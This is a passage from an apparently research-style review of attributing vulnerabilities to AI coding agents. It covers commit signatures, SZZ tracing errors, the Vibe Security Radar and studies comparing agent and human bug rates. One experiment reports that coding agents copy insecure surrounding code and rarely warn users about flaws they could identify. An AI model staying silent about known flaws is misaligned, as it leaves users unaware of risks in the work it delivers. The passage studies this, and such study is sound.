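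Even the combined count is a minimum, because an unknown number of agent-written commits carry no mark. The count also depends on the exact search terms. The researchers' first pattern for Replit, a service that writes and commits code for its users, matched 4 commits in the 2025 snapshot. When they also searched for a trailer that Replit adds to commit messages, the count rose to 312,705.

Agent activity looks very different when measured by pull requests rather than commits. The table compares the census with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five agents. The AIDev figures cover December 2024 to July 2025, and the commit counts cover a period a few months longer.

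| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near absence of Codex and Cursor from the commit record to squash merges. Their search terms may also have contributed, since for Codex they accepted only "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli", which would miss a trailer such as the "Co-authored-by: Codex CI" in Vaughan's example. Either way, a researcher who traced a flaw to a commit written by Codex would probably find no sign of Codex in the commit itself.

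Devin's pull requests and direct commits also contain different kinds of work. Among the pull requests whose titles stated a type of change, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among the direct commits, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. A study that finds agent code through pull requests will therefore include more new features than one that searches commits, and it may find different flaws.

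In the later snapshot, 21,078 projects had configuration files for Claude. Of these, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude signature. The other 36.4% may never have used the agent, or may have used it without adding a signature to its commits.

To check precision, the researchers labelled 495 results by hand. All 184 author-address matches were correct. Message signatures were correct 75.0% of the time in the 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the later one, although the search terms for Replit differed between the two. Tags in authors' names were correct 78.9% of the time in the first snapshot and 86.8% in the second, and some of the errors were people named Claude. The author address is the most precise of these signals, but it misses nearly all Claude Code commits.

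### Reading the metadata correctly and knowing who wrote the code

Two other validation studies seem to disagree about how reliable attribution is. One confirmed every case it could check. The other found that agents had written all the substantive code in only about two thirds of the pull requests credited to them.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected about 302,600 commits whose account, author name, email address or trailer pointed to one of five AI tools. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 using the Git metadata and commit messages, the same information used to select the commits. They confirmed the attribution in all 99 commits they could inspect; the other commit's repository was no longer available. This shows that the search rules rarely mistake ordinary text for an agent's mark, but it does not establish that the agent wrote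 the code, because a commit with a genuine Claude trailer would pass even if a person had rewritten every line.

Rahman and colleagues examined who had made the changes in 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents based on signals such as branch names, bot accounts and credits in the description. One researcher read the commits that changed source files, ignoring trivial edits such as whitespace. A second researcher independently labelled 100 of the 325 pull requests, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

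| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 218 | 67.1% |
| Agent and human | 71 | 21.8% |
| Human only | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. For example, suppose Copilot opens a pull request with a function that does not work, and a developer replaces it before the merge. The branch name and account correctly identify Copilot, so the metadata check succeeds, but the audit would label the pull request "human". It also matters whether authorship is assigned to commits or to whole pull requests. In a mixed pull request, each commit may credit the right author, but a squash merge erases that distinction.

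Attribution was more reliable for Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, than for assistants that a developer supervises. Among the audited pull requests that Rahman and colleagues also used in their main analysis, Devin made substantive changes in 98.4%, compared with 82.8% for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together. A flaw in a pull request attributed to a supervised assistant is therefore more likely to be a person's mistake than a flaw in one attributed to Devin.

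A vulnerability may come from a single line, so when a pull request contains both human and agent commits, the researcher has to find the commit that added that line. Even this can fail, because a developer may commit an agent's output under their own name. Both studies started from work that was marked as an agent's, so neither shows how much unmarked agent code is among the commits that seem human.

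### Agent traces in security advisories

Segal and colleagues applied attribution rules to all 35,774 vulnerability advisories that GitHub had reviewed, which they collected in September 2026. They searched the linked repositories for signs of agents and matched the results to the commits that the advisories cite. After removing matches to people named Devin, they had 469 advisories with some sign of an agent.

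The researchers separated direct attribution, in which the cited commit itself credits an agent, from weaker signs that a project had adopted one. Direct attribution covered 448 advisories. Of these, 447 had a credit in a commit message and four had a bot's name in the author or committer field, so some had both. For the other 21 advisories, the only evidence was that the cited commit had added an instruction or configuration file for an agent. A file that was already in the repository did not count as evidence, because counting it would have classed every fix in a project that uses agents as an agent's work.

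The number of advisories with signs of an agent grew from two published in 2024 to 36 in 2025 and 431 in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September 2026, they made up 6.4% to 9.9% of each month's reviewed advisories. The researchers regard their figures as a minimum because many agents leave no such signs. Some of the growth may come from more tools signing their commits.

These advisories do not show that agents introduced the flaws, because the commits they cite are usually fixes and sometimes tests, releases or copies of a fix for older versions. An agent may well have repaired a mistake that a person made ten years earlier. To find flaws that agents introduced, a researcher would have to look for signs of an agent in the introducing commits.

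### What unmarked agent code does to a comparison

Studies of lifetimes often compare two groups with a hazard ratio. This is the rate at which an event happens in one group divided by the rate in the other, counting only cases where it hasn't happened yet. If the fix rate for agents' flaws is divided by the rate for people's flaws, a ratio above 1 means maintainers fix agents' flaws sooner, and a ratio below 1 means agents' flaws last longer.

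Suppose that each month maintainers fix 10 of every 1,000 open flaws written by people and 15 of every 1,000 written by agents. The true hazard ratio is 1.5. Suppose also that a study's "human" group has 1,000 flaws, of which 300 came from agents that left no mark. In the first month, maintainers fix 7 of the 700 human flaws and, on average, 4.5 of the 300 agent flaws, for a total of 11.5. Dividing 15 by 11.5 gives a measured ratio of about 1.3.

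In general, if the true ratio is *r* and a share *u* of the human group is really agent code, the ratio at the start is:

measured ratio = *r* / (1 − *u* + *ur*)

The table shows the effect for two true ratios.

| Unmarked agent code in the "human" group | Measured ratio if the true ratio is 1.5 | Measured ratio if the true ratio is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 0.59 |
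| 50% | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 1.11 | 0.77 |

The measured ratio moves towards 1 in both cases, so unmarked code makes the difference look smaller whether agents' flaws last longer or shorter than people's. The error changes slightly over time. When the true ratio is 1.5, maintainers fix the agent flaws in the human group faster than the human ones, so the share of agent flaws in that group falls. If that share is 30% at the start, the measured ratio rises from 1.30 to about 1.34 by the time maintainers have fixed half of the flaws that people wrote.

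Flaws written by humans but attributed to agents lower the measured ratio further. If they made up 6.2% of the agent group, the same share as in the pull request audit, the ratio in the main example would fall from 1.30 to 1.28.

A researcher who knew what share of the human group was unmarked agent code could calculate the true ratio from the measured one. If the measured ratio were 1.3, the true ratio would also be 1.3 if that share were zero, but about 1.86 if it were half. The calculation also assumes that marked and unmarked agent code have similar flaws. They may not, because a programmer who accepts a few suggested lines at a time probably checks them differently from someone who merges an agent's whole pull request.

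The 30% is only an illustration, since no reliable estimate exists. Farhad and Dass found an AI signal in 2.2% of the roughly 321,000 commits they scanned. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one marked commit, marked commits rose from 1.6% of activity (excluding conventional bots) in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 statements by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code. Those company figures include inline completions, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that marked commits account for only part of the AI's work. Liu and colleagues decided against a human comparison group because they could not be sure that humans wrote the unmarked commits.

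Uneven marking also makes tools that sign their commits look worse than tools that do not. Suppose two agents each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, and one signs 90% of its commits while the other signs 10%. A count based on signatures would attribute about 90 vulnerabilities to the first agent and 10 to the second, and would treat the second agent's other 90 as human mistakes. Segal and colleagues found Claude in 68.3% of the advisories with direct attribution, but they warn that tools differ in how consistently they sign and that such figures do not measure market share or security.

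Dividing each tool's flaws by its number of signed commits removes much of this bias, because unsigned commits are left out of both counts. This works only if the signed commits are typical of the tool's work. If developers leave the trailer on for routine changes and turn it off for sensitive ones, the rate will still be wrong.

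## How large and frequent commits distort the trace

SZZ works best when each commit makes one small change and later commits rarely touch the same lines. Coding agents can add thousands of lines in one commit or revise the same file several times a day. Either pattern can cause SZZ to trace a flaw to the wrong commit, even if every commit lists the correct author.

### Commits that add thousands of lines

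Agents' commits seem to be larger than people's, although the direct evidence is thin. Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median OpenHands commit added 52 lines and the largest added 143,802, while the median human commit added 28. Fourteen commits in each group added more than 100 lines, which is 34% of the OpenHands commits and 24% of the human ones. With so few commits, that difference could easily be due to chance.

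Agents can also commit very often. Liu and colleagues counted 3,957 commits by Claude in Anthropic's claudes-c-compiler repository. These commits added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks, or about 126 lines per commit, so the volume came more from the number of commits than from their size.

Blame leads to a large commit in proportion to the commit's share of the code. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines, 6,000 of which came from an agent's first commit. Running blame on a random line leads to that commit 60% of the time. If SZZ traces 60 of the project's 100 known flaws to it, that isn't evidence that the agent's code is more flawed than the rest. If a fix deletes three lines in unrelated places, blame on at least one of them would lead to the agent's commit 94% of the time, even if the flaw came from another commit.

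Even a correct trace to a large commit explains little about why the flaw was written. If the commit contains both a login page and a database layer, tracing a missing permission check to it doesn't show which task went wrong or which of the developer's instructions led to the mistake. The commit's date is still usable, so large commits are less of a problem for studying how long flaws last than for studying what causes them.

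Some variants of SZZ handle large commits badly. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (Petrulio, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) tested five variants on Mozilla's code, where developers record which earlier change caused a bug. L-SZZ, which picks the largest candidate commit, made 377 of the 547 misses that only one variant made. It often picked a big refactoring instead of the small change that had caused the bug.

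AG-SZZ sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one case, the commit that caused the bug had changed more than 150 lines, so AG-SZZ treated it as a refactoring, skipped it and stopped at the commit that created the file. L-SZZ could therefore blame an agent's large commits too often, while AG-SZZ could miss them.

### Fixes that change unrelated code

Large fixing commits also cause errors, because SZZ traces every line that a fix deletes. Software engineers call a commit "tangled" if it mixes unrelated changes. Suppose an agent adds the missing permission check from the earlier example and, in the same commit, rewrites 40 lines of logging code. Adding the check deletes no lines, so SZZ traces only the old logging lines, which lead to several commits unrelated to the flaw. If the fix had contained only the check, the researcher would have seen that the trace had failed. The tangled fix instead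 produces the wrong date and author.

Published accuracy scores may not apply to fixes like this. *V-SZZ* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) tested its method only on fixes that deleted one to five lines.

### Tracing whole pull requests

After a squash merge, git blame attributes every line of a pull request to the same commit, so the researcher can't tell the order in which the agent or the developer wrote them. The researcher can treat all projects alike by tracing pull requests instead of commits. This means running SZZ on every commit in the fixing pull request and counting each earlier pull request that contains a candidate bug-introducing commit.

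Petrulio and colleagues tested this approach on 5,348 pairs of causes and fixes at Mozilla, where one task may span many commits. Basic SZZ found 49% of the tasks that had caused bugs (recall), but only 19% of the tasks it returned were correct (precision). For the 1,586 pairs in which the cause and the fix were each a single commit, precision rose to 58% and recall hardly changed. On 145 pairs of GitHub pull requests, basic SZZ returned 861 candidates, of which 76 were correct.

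Many of the false candidates came from commits in the fixing pull request that had little to do with the bug. When the researchers removed every fixing commit that led to a wrong answer, the number of candidates fell from 861 to 259, and the same 76 were correct. They could do this only because they already knew the answers. A classifier that predicted which commits to leave out raised the F1 score of R-SZZ only from 0.39 to 0.41.

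Squashing would make every fix a single commit, but it probably wouldn't bring the higher precision seen in the tasks that Mozilla's developers finished in one commit, because the unrelated lines would still be there. Those tasks were probably smaller to begin with.

Accuracy improves if a study only needs to know which release first contained the flaw. On the text editor Vim, Qi and colleagues report an F1 score of 76% for finding the introducing commit and 95% for finding the affected versions, because a wrong commit often belongs to the same release as the right one. For a flaw that lasted years, a release date is precise enough. But it can't show whether an agent or a person introduced the flaw if both contributed to the release.

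### When a line changes but the flaw stays

Frequent commits distort the date even if each one is small, because any harmless edit to a vulnerable line can hide the commit that introduced the flaw. Renaming the database table did this in the query example.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a flaw lasts exactly 12 months, and programmers or agents harmlessly rewrite its line at random, 0.1 times a month on average. Last-change blame measures the time from the fix back to the latest rewrite, or to the original commit if there was no rewrite. The chance that nobody rewrote the line in the *t* months before the fix is e^(−0.1*t*). Adding up this chance over the 12 months gives the average traced age:

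average traced age = (1 − e^(−0.1 × 12)) / 0.1 ≈ 7.0 months

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Harmless rewrites per month | Flaws traced to their true date | Average traced age |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79% | 10.7 months |
| 0.05 | 55% | 9.0 months |
| 0.1 | 30% | 7.0 months |
| 0.2 | 9% | 4.5 months |
| 0.3 | 3% | 3.2 months |

If one project rewrites its lines twice as often as another, its flaws will look younger even if they last just as long. In heavily edited code, last-change blame mostly measures how often the lines change, because the average traced age can't exceed the average interval between rewrites. At 0.1 rewrites a month, flaws that lasted ten years would have an average traced age of ten months, only three months more than flaws that lasted one year.

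A harmless rewrite changes the author that blame reports as well as the date. Suppose people wrote all 100 flaws in a project, each flaw lasted 12 months, and agents made half of the harmless rewrites. At 0.1 rewrites per flaw per month, blame would attribute 35 of the flaws to agents, with an average age of 4.8 months, and 65 to people, with an average age of 8.1 months. A researcher would conclude that maintainers fix agents' flaws sooner, although agents had written none of them.

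The model is heavily simplified, and its rates are only illustrations. A fix that deletes several lines offers several chances to reach the original commit, though one edit often rewrites neighbouring lines together. Some harmless rewriting certainly happens. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which up to 15.5% of updates to methods were non-essential edits such as renames.

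A flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, shows how far rewriting a line can move the estimated date of a flaw. CVE-2015-1830 let attackers place files in any folder on the server. The last commit to change the vulnerable line added code to strip slashes from file names but did not remove the flaw. Bao and colleagues found that dating the flaw from that commit would imply that no released version was vulnerable. The flaw had been there since the line's first version and affected the 5.x releases before 5.11.2.

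*Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) describes a vulnerable line whose last edit changed only spaces. Git's manual lists options that make blame ignore whitespace and detect lines moved within or between files, but these wouldn't help with a renamed variable.

Last-change blame can also make a bug look older than it is. *AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared blame's results with the known causes of the bugs that 2,102 ordinary fixes addressed.

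| Position of the introducing commit | Share of 2,272 introducing commits |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that blame returned | 57.2% |
| Earlier than the blamed commit | 10.3% |
| Later than the blamed commit | 17.7% |
| No blame possible, because the fix only added lines | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

The 10.3% are the cases that fit the rewriting model. The 17.7% are the reverse, as when a configuration change exposes a problem in older code and the fix then changes that older code. In this sample, blame was more often too early than too late. The balance may differ for vulnerabilities, since Bao and colleagues cite research in which more than half had been present since the first version. It may also differ in code that agents rewrite often, but nobody has measured this.

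Searching further back recovers many of these cases. Shi and colleagues found that going back through 24 earlier commits to the same files covered 80% of the causes that came before the blamed commit. But if an agent splits its work into many small commits, 24 commits may span only a few days.

### Going back to the earliest commit

In the model, the line was unsafe from the start, so V-SZZ would give the correct age of 12 months. If the line had been safe for 24 months before an edit made it vulnerable, V-SZZ would still date the flaw from the earliest commit and give an age of 36 months, three times the true figure.

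Tanish, Okhravi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceVIC*, describe a real case in the Linux kernel, CVE-2014-2309, in which an attacker could exhaust a computer's memory by making it store too many network routes. The history of the vulnerable line ran as follows:

1. Two commits changed the line's arguments without making it unsafe.
2. A third commit added a flag called DST_NOCOUNT, which exempted new routes from the count that was meant to limit them. This introduced the flaw.
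3. Two more commits changed other arguments and kept the flag.
4. The fix applied the flag only to some routes.

Last-change blame returns a commit from step 3, which is too late. The earliest commit comes from step 1, before the flaw existed.

The earliest-commit rule can also identify the wrong author. If an agent's edit makes a person's safe line vulnerable, the rule attributes the flaw to the person. A study that compares agents with people should therefore report its results under both this rule and last-change blame.

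TraceVIC ranks all the commits in a line's history instead of using either rule. Its model, trained on Linux kernel vulnerabilities, estimates how much each change contributed to the flaw. On 79 vulnerabilities from four other C and C++ projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg, its precision was 0.86 and its recall 0.84. Those projects are long established, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on lines that agents rewrite every few weeks.

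### Diff algorithms and token-level blame

SZZ blames the lines that Git lists as deleted in a fix, but there is often more than one reasonable way to list them. When a fix rewrites a block of code, some old lines, such as closing brackets and return statements, may also appear in the new version. One comparison algorithm may match such a line with its new copy and treat it as unchanged, while another lists it as deleted and gives SZZ an extra line to blame.

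Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that changing only the diff algorithm changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) recommends Histogram, which Git offers as an alternative to its default algorithm. The choice of algorithm is likely to matter more for large rewrites, because they contain more repeated lines to match. Researchers can at least state which algorithm they used and check whether using the other changes their results.

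Blame also works on whole lines, so changing one word wrongly reassigns the rest of the line to the new commit. In *cregit*, German, Adams and Stewart (2019) instead tracked tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. Their method splits each line into tokens and then runs blame on the tokenised files (*An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits*, 2024). In five large open-source systems, it identified the commit that introduced a token 94.5% to 99.2% of the time, compared with 75% to 91% for ordinary blame.

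Tracking tokens would help with the kernel flaw above. Both later commits left the DST_NOCOUNT flag in place, so blame on that token leads to the commit that introduced the vulnerability. But the researcher has to know which token to choose, because the fix deleted none. It only added a condition in front of the flag, so a token-level version of SZZ that blamed only deleted tokens would have returned nothing. Tracking smaller units corrects some dates but creates more ghost commits.

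Token-level blame should also work well when an agent renames variables or reformats code, since most of the tokens stay the same. It will help less if the agent replaces the code with a different implementation that has the same flaw.

### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

Agents can also spread an existing flaw by imitating the code around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical programming tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the related code was.

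In one experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a repository that already held up to five others. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. The researchers tested whether each result worked and then attacked it. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty repository, while secure ones raised it by 4.4.

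The other experiment used real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern and one where it followed an insecure pattern. The researchers then used an input known to trigger the original flaw to check whether the agent had reproduced it.

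| | New web applications | Missing code in C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96 | 20 pairs |
| Models tested | 3 | 5 |
| Average gap between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
| Range across models | Up to 12.5 points | 25.0 to 49.0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, writing secure code 91% of the time when the surrounding code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the C and C++ projects because the agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the task.

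The 35-point gap applies only where similar code exists nearby. An automatic search found a similar site for 253 of 804 candidate flaws, and the researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand to choose the 20 they used. They also edited the surrounding code. The experiment therefore shows that agents copy flaws, but not how often they do so in ordinary projects.

Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or reminding them about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average. When asked to explain the code instead, they cited another place with a similar flaw 76.5% of the time. Unless asked, the agents rarely warned the user, and three of the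 five models never did.

A copied flaw has a new introducing commit but an older cause. Suppose an agent is working on the library whose download feature let visitors read private files. On day 200 it adds an export feature and copies the unchecked file path from the download code. On day 430 the maintainers fix the download feature, but nobody notices the copy. SZZ records one flaw that lasted 426 days. The copy is still exploitable, and it will not appear in the data until someone fixes it too. Attackers who read the first fix may find the copy before then, since the fix shows them what to look for.

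If one commit repairs several copies of a flaw, SZZ may return a correct introducing commit for each. R-SZZ and L-SZZ would keep only one and discard the rest as false candidates. If the researcher turns on blame's option for detecting copied lines, an exact copy may trace back to the original's date and author. This identifies where the flaw came from but gives the wrong start date for the copy's lifetime.

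To count copies properly, researchers would have to search the repository for similar code after every fix. They would then record each confirmed copy as a separate flaw, with its own start date and no end date until someone repairs it.

### Signs that a trace is failing

An analyst can detect many of these problems without knowing the true introducing commits.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
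|---|---|---|
| Many candidates for one fix | A tangled fix, or lines with many later edits | Trace only the lines that repair the flaw |
| A few commits receive most of the blame | Large first commits or mass reformatting | Compare each commit's share of the flaws with its share of the lines |
| The latest and earliest candidates are far apart | Repeated rewriting | Read the versions in between to find where the flaw appeared |
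| The traced date is later than a release known to have the flaw | A rewrite that hid the original commit | Continue the trace from that release |
| The result depends on the diff algorithm or blame options | Repeated, moved or reformatted lines | Read the fix by hand |

Two or three candidates are not unusual. Shi and colleagues found more than one candidate in 36.6% of the cases where blame found the true commit. When Petrulio and colleagues traced pull requests, they got almost six candidates per fix, and fewer than one in ten was correct.

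Tracing a random sample of ordinary lines from the same files gives a useful comparison. If those lines are about as old as the flawed ones and agents wrote the same share of them, the results may reflect only who edited the files and when. In the 10,000-line project, 60% of ordinary lines would trace to the agent's first commit, the same share as the flaws.

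## What tracing has found in agent code so far

Researchers at Georgia Tech have traced dozens of publicly reported vulnerabilities to commits marked as an AI tool's work. Three other analyses used SZZ to trace ordinary bugs and found that agents cause about as many as people do, or fewer. None of this work reports how long agents' vulnerabilities lasted. The results on ordinary bugs are less reassuring than they look, mainly because most agent code is new.

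### How the Vibe Security Radar finds a case

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. SSLab is the university's Systems Software & Security Lab, and "vibe coding" means letting an AI write software and shipping it with little or no review. The radar covers advisories from May 2025 onwards. According to the method page of Vibe Security Radar, each case goes through these steps:

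1. The software loads advisories in bulk from public databases, including entries that GitHub has not reviewed.
2. It looks for the fixing commit in the advisory's links. If there is none, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability's identifier.
3. A language model reads the fix and identifies the type of flaw, its root cause and the files that matter for security.
4. The software runs SZZ-style blame on those files only.
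5. It checks each blamed commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools, and ignores routine automation such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies.
6. For each commit with an AI signature, the language model decides whether that commit really introduced the vulnerability. If it rejects all of them, the case is dropped.

Limiting blame to the relevant files removes some of the noise from tangled fixes. The last step should remove false cases where an agent only edited a line that was already vulnerable. However, it examines only commits with an AI signature, so it can't recover a case that ended at step 5 because a person's later edit hid the agent's commit from blame.

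Flaws fixed only by adding lines, such as a missing login check, are another likely gap. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026), Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, gives software built without authentication as a typical agent mistake.

According to its README, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* follows a more thorough process. It uses GitHub's records to break squash merges back into their original commits. After a first screening, a language model with access to the repository investigates each remaining case, using up to 50 tool calls. The model judges whether AI-authored code helped cause the vulnerability, which is a looser test than whether it introduced the vulnerability.

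The first screening has a precision of about 80%, according to the README, but there is no figure for the final list. The checks have also changed. According to the project notes for *Vibe Security Radar*, a single investigating model replaced an earlier vote among three models. The method page lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the verifier, while recent dashboard entries list GPT-5.4. Cases from different months may therefore have passed different checks.

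### One case, from advisory to verdict

Five of the ten recent cases on the dashboard come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. One of them, CVE-2026-31998, is in the plugin that connects OpenClaw to the messaging program Synology Chat. A setting in the plugin restricts direct messages to users on a list. If the owner turned the setting on but left the list empty, the plugin accepted messages from everyone instead of no one. Anyone who could send messages through Synology could then make the assistant act for them.

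For this case, the radar starts from the advisory and finds the fix. The language model then has to identify the root cause, which is how the plugin handles an empty list. Running blame on the relevant files has to lead to a commit with an AI signature, and the model has to confirm that this commit caused the flaw. The published entry lists the flaw as high severity, written in TypeScript, introduced by Claude Code and verified by GPT-5.4.

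The entry does not list the dates of the introducing and fixing commits, but OpenClaw's version numbers follow the calendar, so the versions in the advisories give approximate dates.

| Date in version number | What the advisories imply |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | This version is not listed as affected |
| 22 February 2026 | First affected version |
| 23 February 2026 | Last affected version |
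| 1 March 2026 | This version is not listed as affected |

The flaw was therefore in the current release for one to seven days. If OpenClaw's releases include everything merged by that date, the code lifetime was at most about ten days. The radar had listed the case by 24 March.

This calculation works only because the advisory gives both the first and the last affected version. The other four OpenClaw entries give only the first unaffected release. For example, CVE-2026-22171 let attackers write files outside a temporary folder in versions before 2026.2.19. That release shows when the flaw was fixed, but dating its introduction would require finding the commit that added it.

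The radar must already identify both that commit and the fix for every case it accepts, so it could publish a code lifetime for each one. Neither its dashboard nor its method page gives these lifetimes.

### What the count includes

By 24 March 2026, when the dashboard's coverage ends, the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. It rated 43 of them high or critical. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the radar could trace, so it could not have linked the other 35,600 or so to AI tools. The 78 are 0.17% of all the advisories and about 0.7% of those with a traceable fix.

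The monthly numbers rose quickly. Georgia Tech counted about 18 cases in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* breaks down the March cases by tool: 27 for Claude Code, 4 for GitHub Copilot, 2 for Devin, and 1 each for Cursor and Aether. Zhao says Claude Code leads mostly because it signs its commits.

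Zhao calls the total a lower bound because the radar can't detect an AI tool that left no signature. His main example is OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories in March 2026 and seemed to be largely vibe-coded. Its developers had removed most of the AI traces, so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times the detected one, or roughly 400 to 700 cases.

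That estimate is a judgement, since nobody has checked a random sample of the unmarked cases. OpenClaw may also be a poor guide to other projects. If agents wrote all 300 of its flaws, the radar found about one in fifteen, but few projects are so heavily vibe-coded or have had their signatures removed so thoroughly. OpenClaw also supplied about a quarter of the radar's confirmed cases, and by late September Segal and colleagues had counted 629 reviewed advisories for it, more than for any other project.

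The README calls the numbers a "strict lower bound", which would be true only if every listed case were correct. If 20% were wrong, for example, only about 62 of the 78 would be real. The total is still likely to be an underestimate, because unmarked cases probably far outnumber false ones.

### Why the count is neither a rate nor a lifetime

*SWE-chat* (2026) ran the scanner Semgrep before and after each commit to count new security warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for those that people wrote alone. These warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, but they allow a comparison between the groups.

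Dividing the radar's cases by all advisories does not show what share of vulnerabilities AI caused. Zhao told The Register that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be far safer than human code, which he considers implausible. He attributes the low number to cases the radar cannot detect.

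The age of the code is another reason. The 4% refers to new commits, while advisories published in 2026 cover code of every age, including code that long predates coding agents. Even with perfect detection, agents' share of advisories would lag well behind their share of new commits.

The monthly increase is also hard to interpret. Suppose agents add 100 vulnerabilities to public projects every month, and 2% of the undiscovered ones are found each month. The first month produces 2 cases, the second about 4, the third about 6 and the twelfth about 21. The monthly count grows about tenfold even though agents add flaws at a constant rate and nobody searches any harder.

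Both of those things were probably changing too. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a large jump in vulnerability reports around 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Use of Mythos before the announcement may already have raised the number of reports in March, the radar's busiest month.

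The count also doesn't show how long flaws last. Suppose one group of projects contains 100 agent-written vulnerabilities, and maintainers find and fix 10% of those remaining each month. Another group contains 1,000, and maintainers find and fix 1% of those remaining each month. Each group adds 10 cases to the count in the first month, but at those rates a flaw lasts 10 months on average in the first group and more than eight years in the second.

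Even publishing the lifetimes of the 78 cases would not show how long flaws written by agents usually last. Khosravani and Mockus found the first Claude Code commits in March 2025, so no Claude Code flaw on the list can have lasted more than about 13 months. Because of right truncation, the list includes the Synology flaw, which maintainers fixed within days, but omits any flaw from the same week that is still undiscovered.

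### Three analyses of ordinary bugs

Ordinary bugs are much more common than vulnerabilities, so researchers can compare agents with people directly. All three analyses use some form of SZZ, but they measure different things.

| Analysis | What it measures | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-request study | Share of merged pull requests with at least one bug-introducing commit | Slightly lower than for people |
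| Census | How often an agent made the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it, relative to the agent's share of commits | 0.33 to 0.56, where 1 is the level expected by chance |
| Analysis of 112,000 commits | Odds that a commit introduced a bug, relative to a human commit of similar size | 0.57 and 0.75 for two types of agent |

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects in the AIDev dataset. The two groups came from the same projects and periods. The study identified fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix", then traced them with the version of SZZ in PyDriller, a tool for analysing repositories.

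For each project, the researchers divided the time between the first and last agent pull request into four equal periods. Agents had a lower share of bug-introducing pull requests in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, and even then it was negligible in size. The agents' share also fell significantly between the second and third periods. The researchers suggest that reviewers had learned how to check agents' work or that the agents had improved.

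Khosravani and Mockus used a cruder method in their census of agent commits. For each bug fix made by a person, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. If agents make 10% of a project's commits, about 10% of the fixes would follow an agent's commit by chance. If only 5% do, the ratio of observed to expected is 0.5. They found ratios of 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, and took this as evidence that agents do not introduce more defects than people.

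The third analysis, swatiahuja1's post *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, covers 112,382 commits in 28 public repositories over about a year. Its method for detecting agents had a precision of 96.2% in a blind test on 124 commits. The analysis separates agents that work almost alone, such as Devin, from those that a developer steers, such as Claude Code. It adjusts for the project, the lines added and deleted, and the number of files changed.

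The odds ratio was 0.57 for the steered agents (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.76) and 0.75 for the more independent agents (0.43 to 0.95). If 10% of human commits introduced a bug, an odds ratio of 0.57 would mean that about 6% of comparable agent commits did.

### Newer code has had less time to show its bugs

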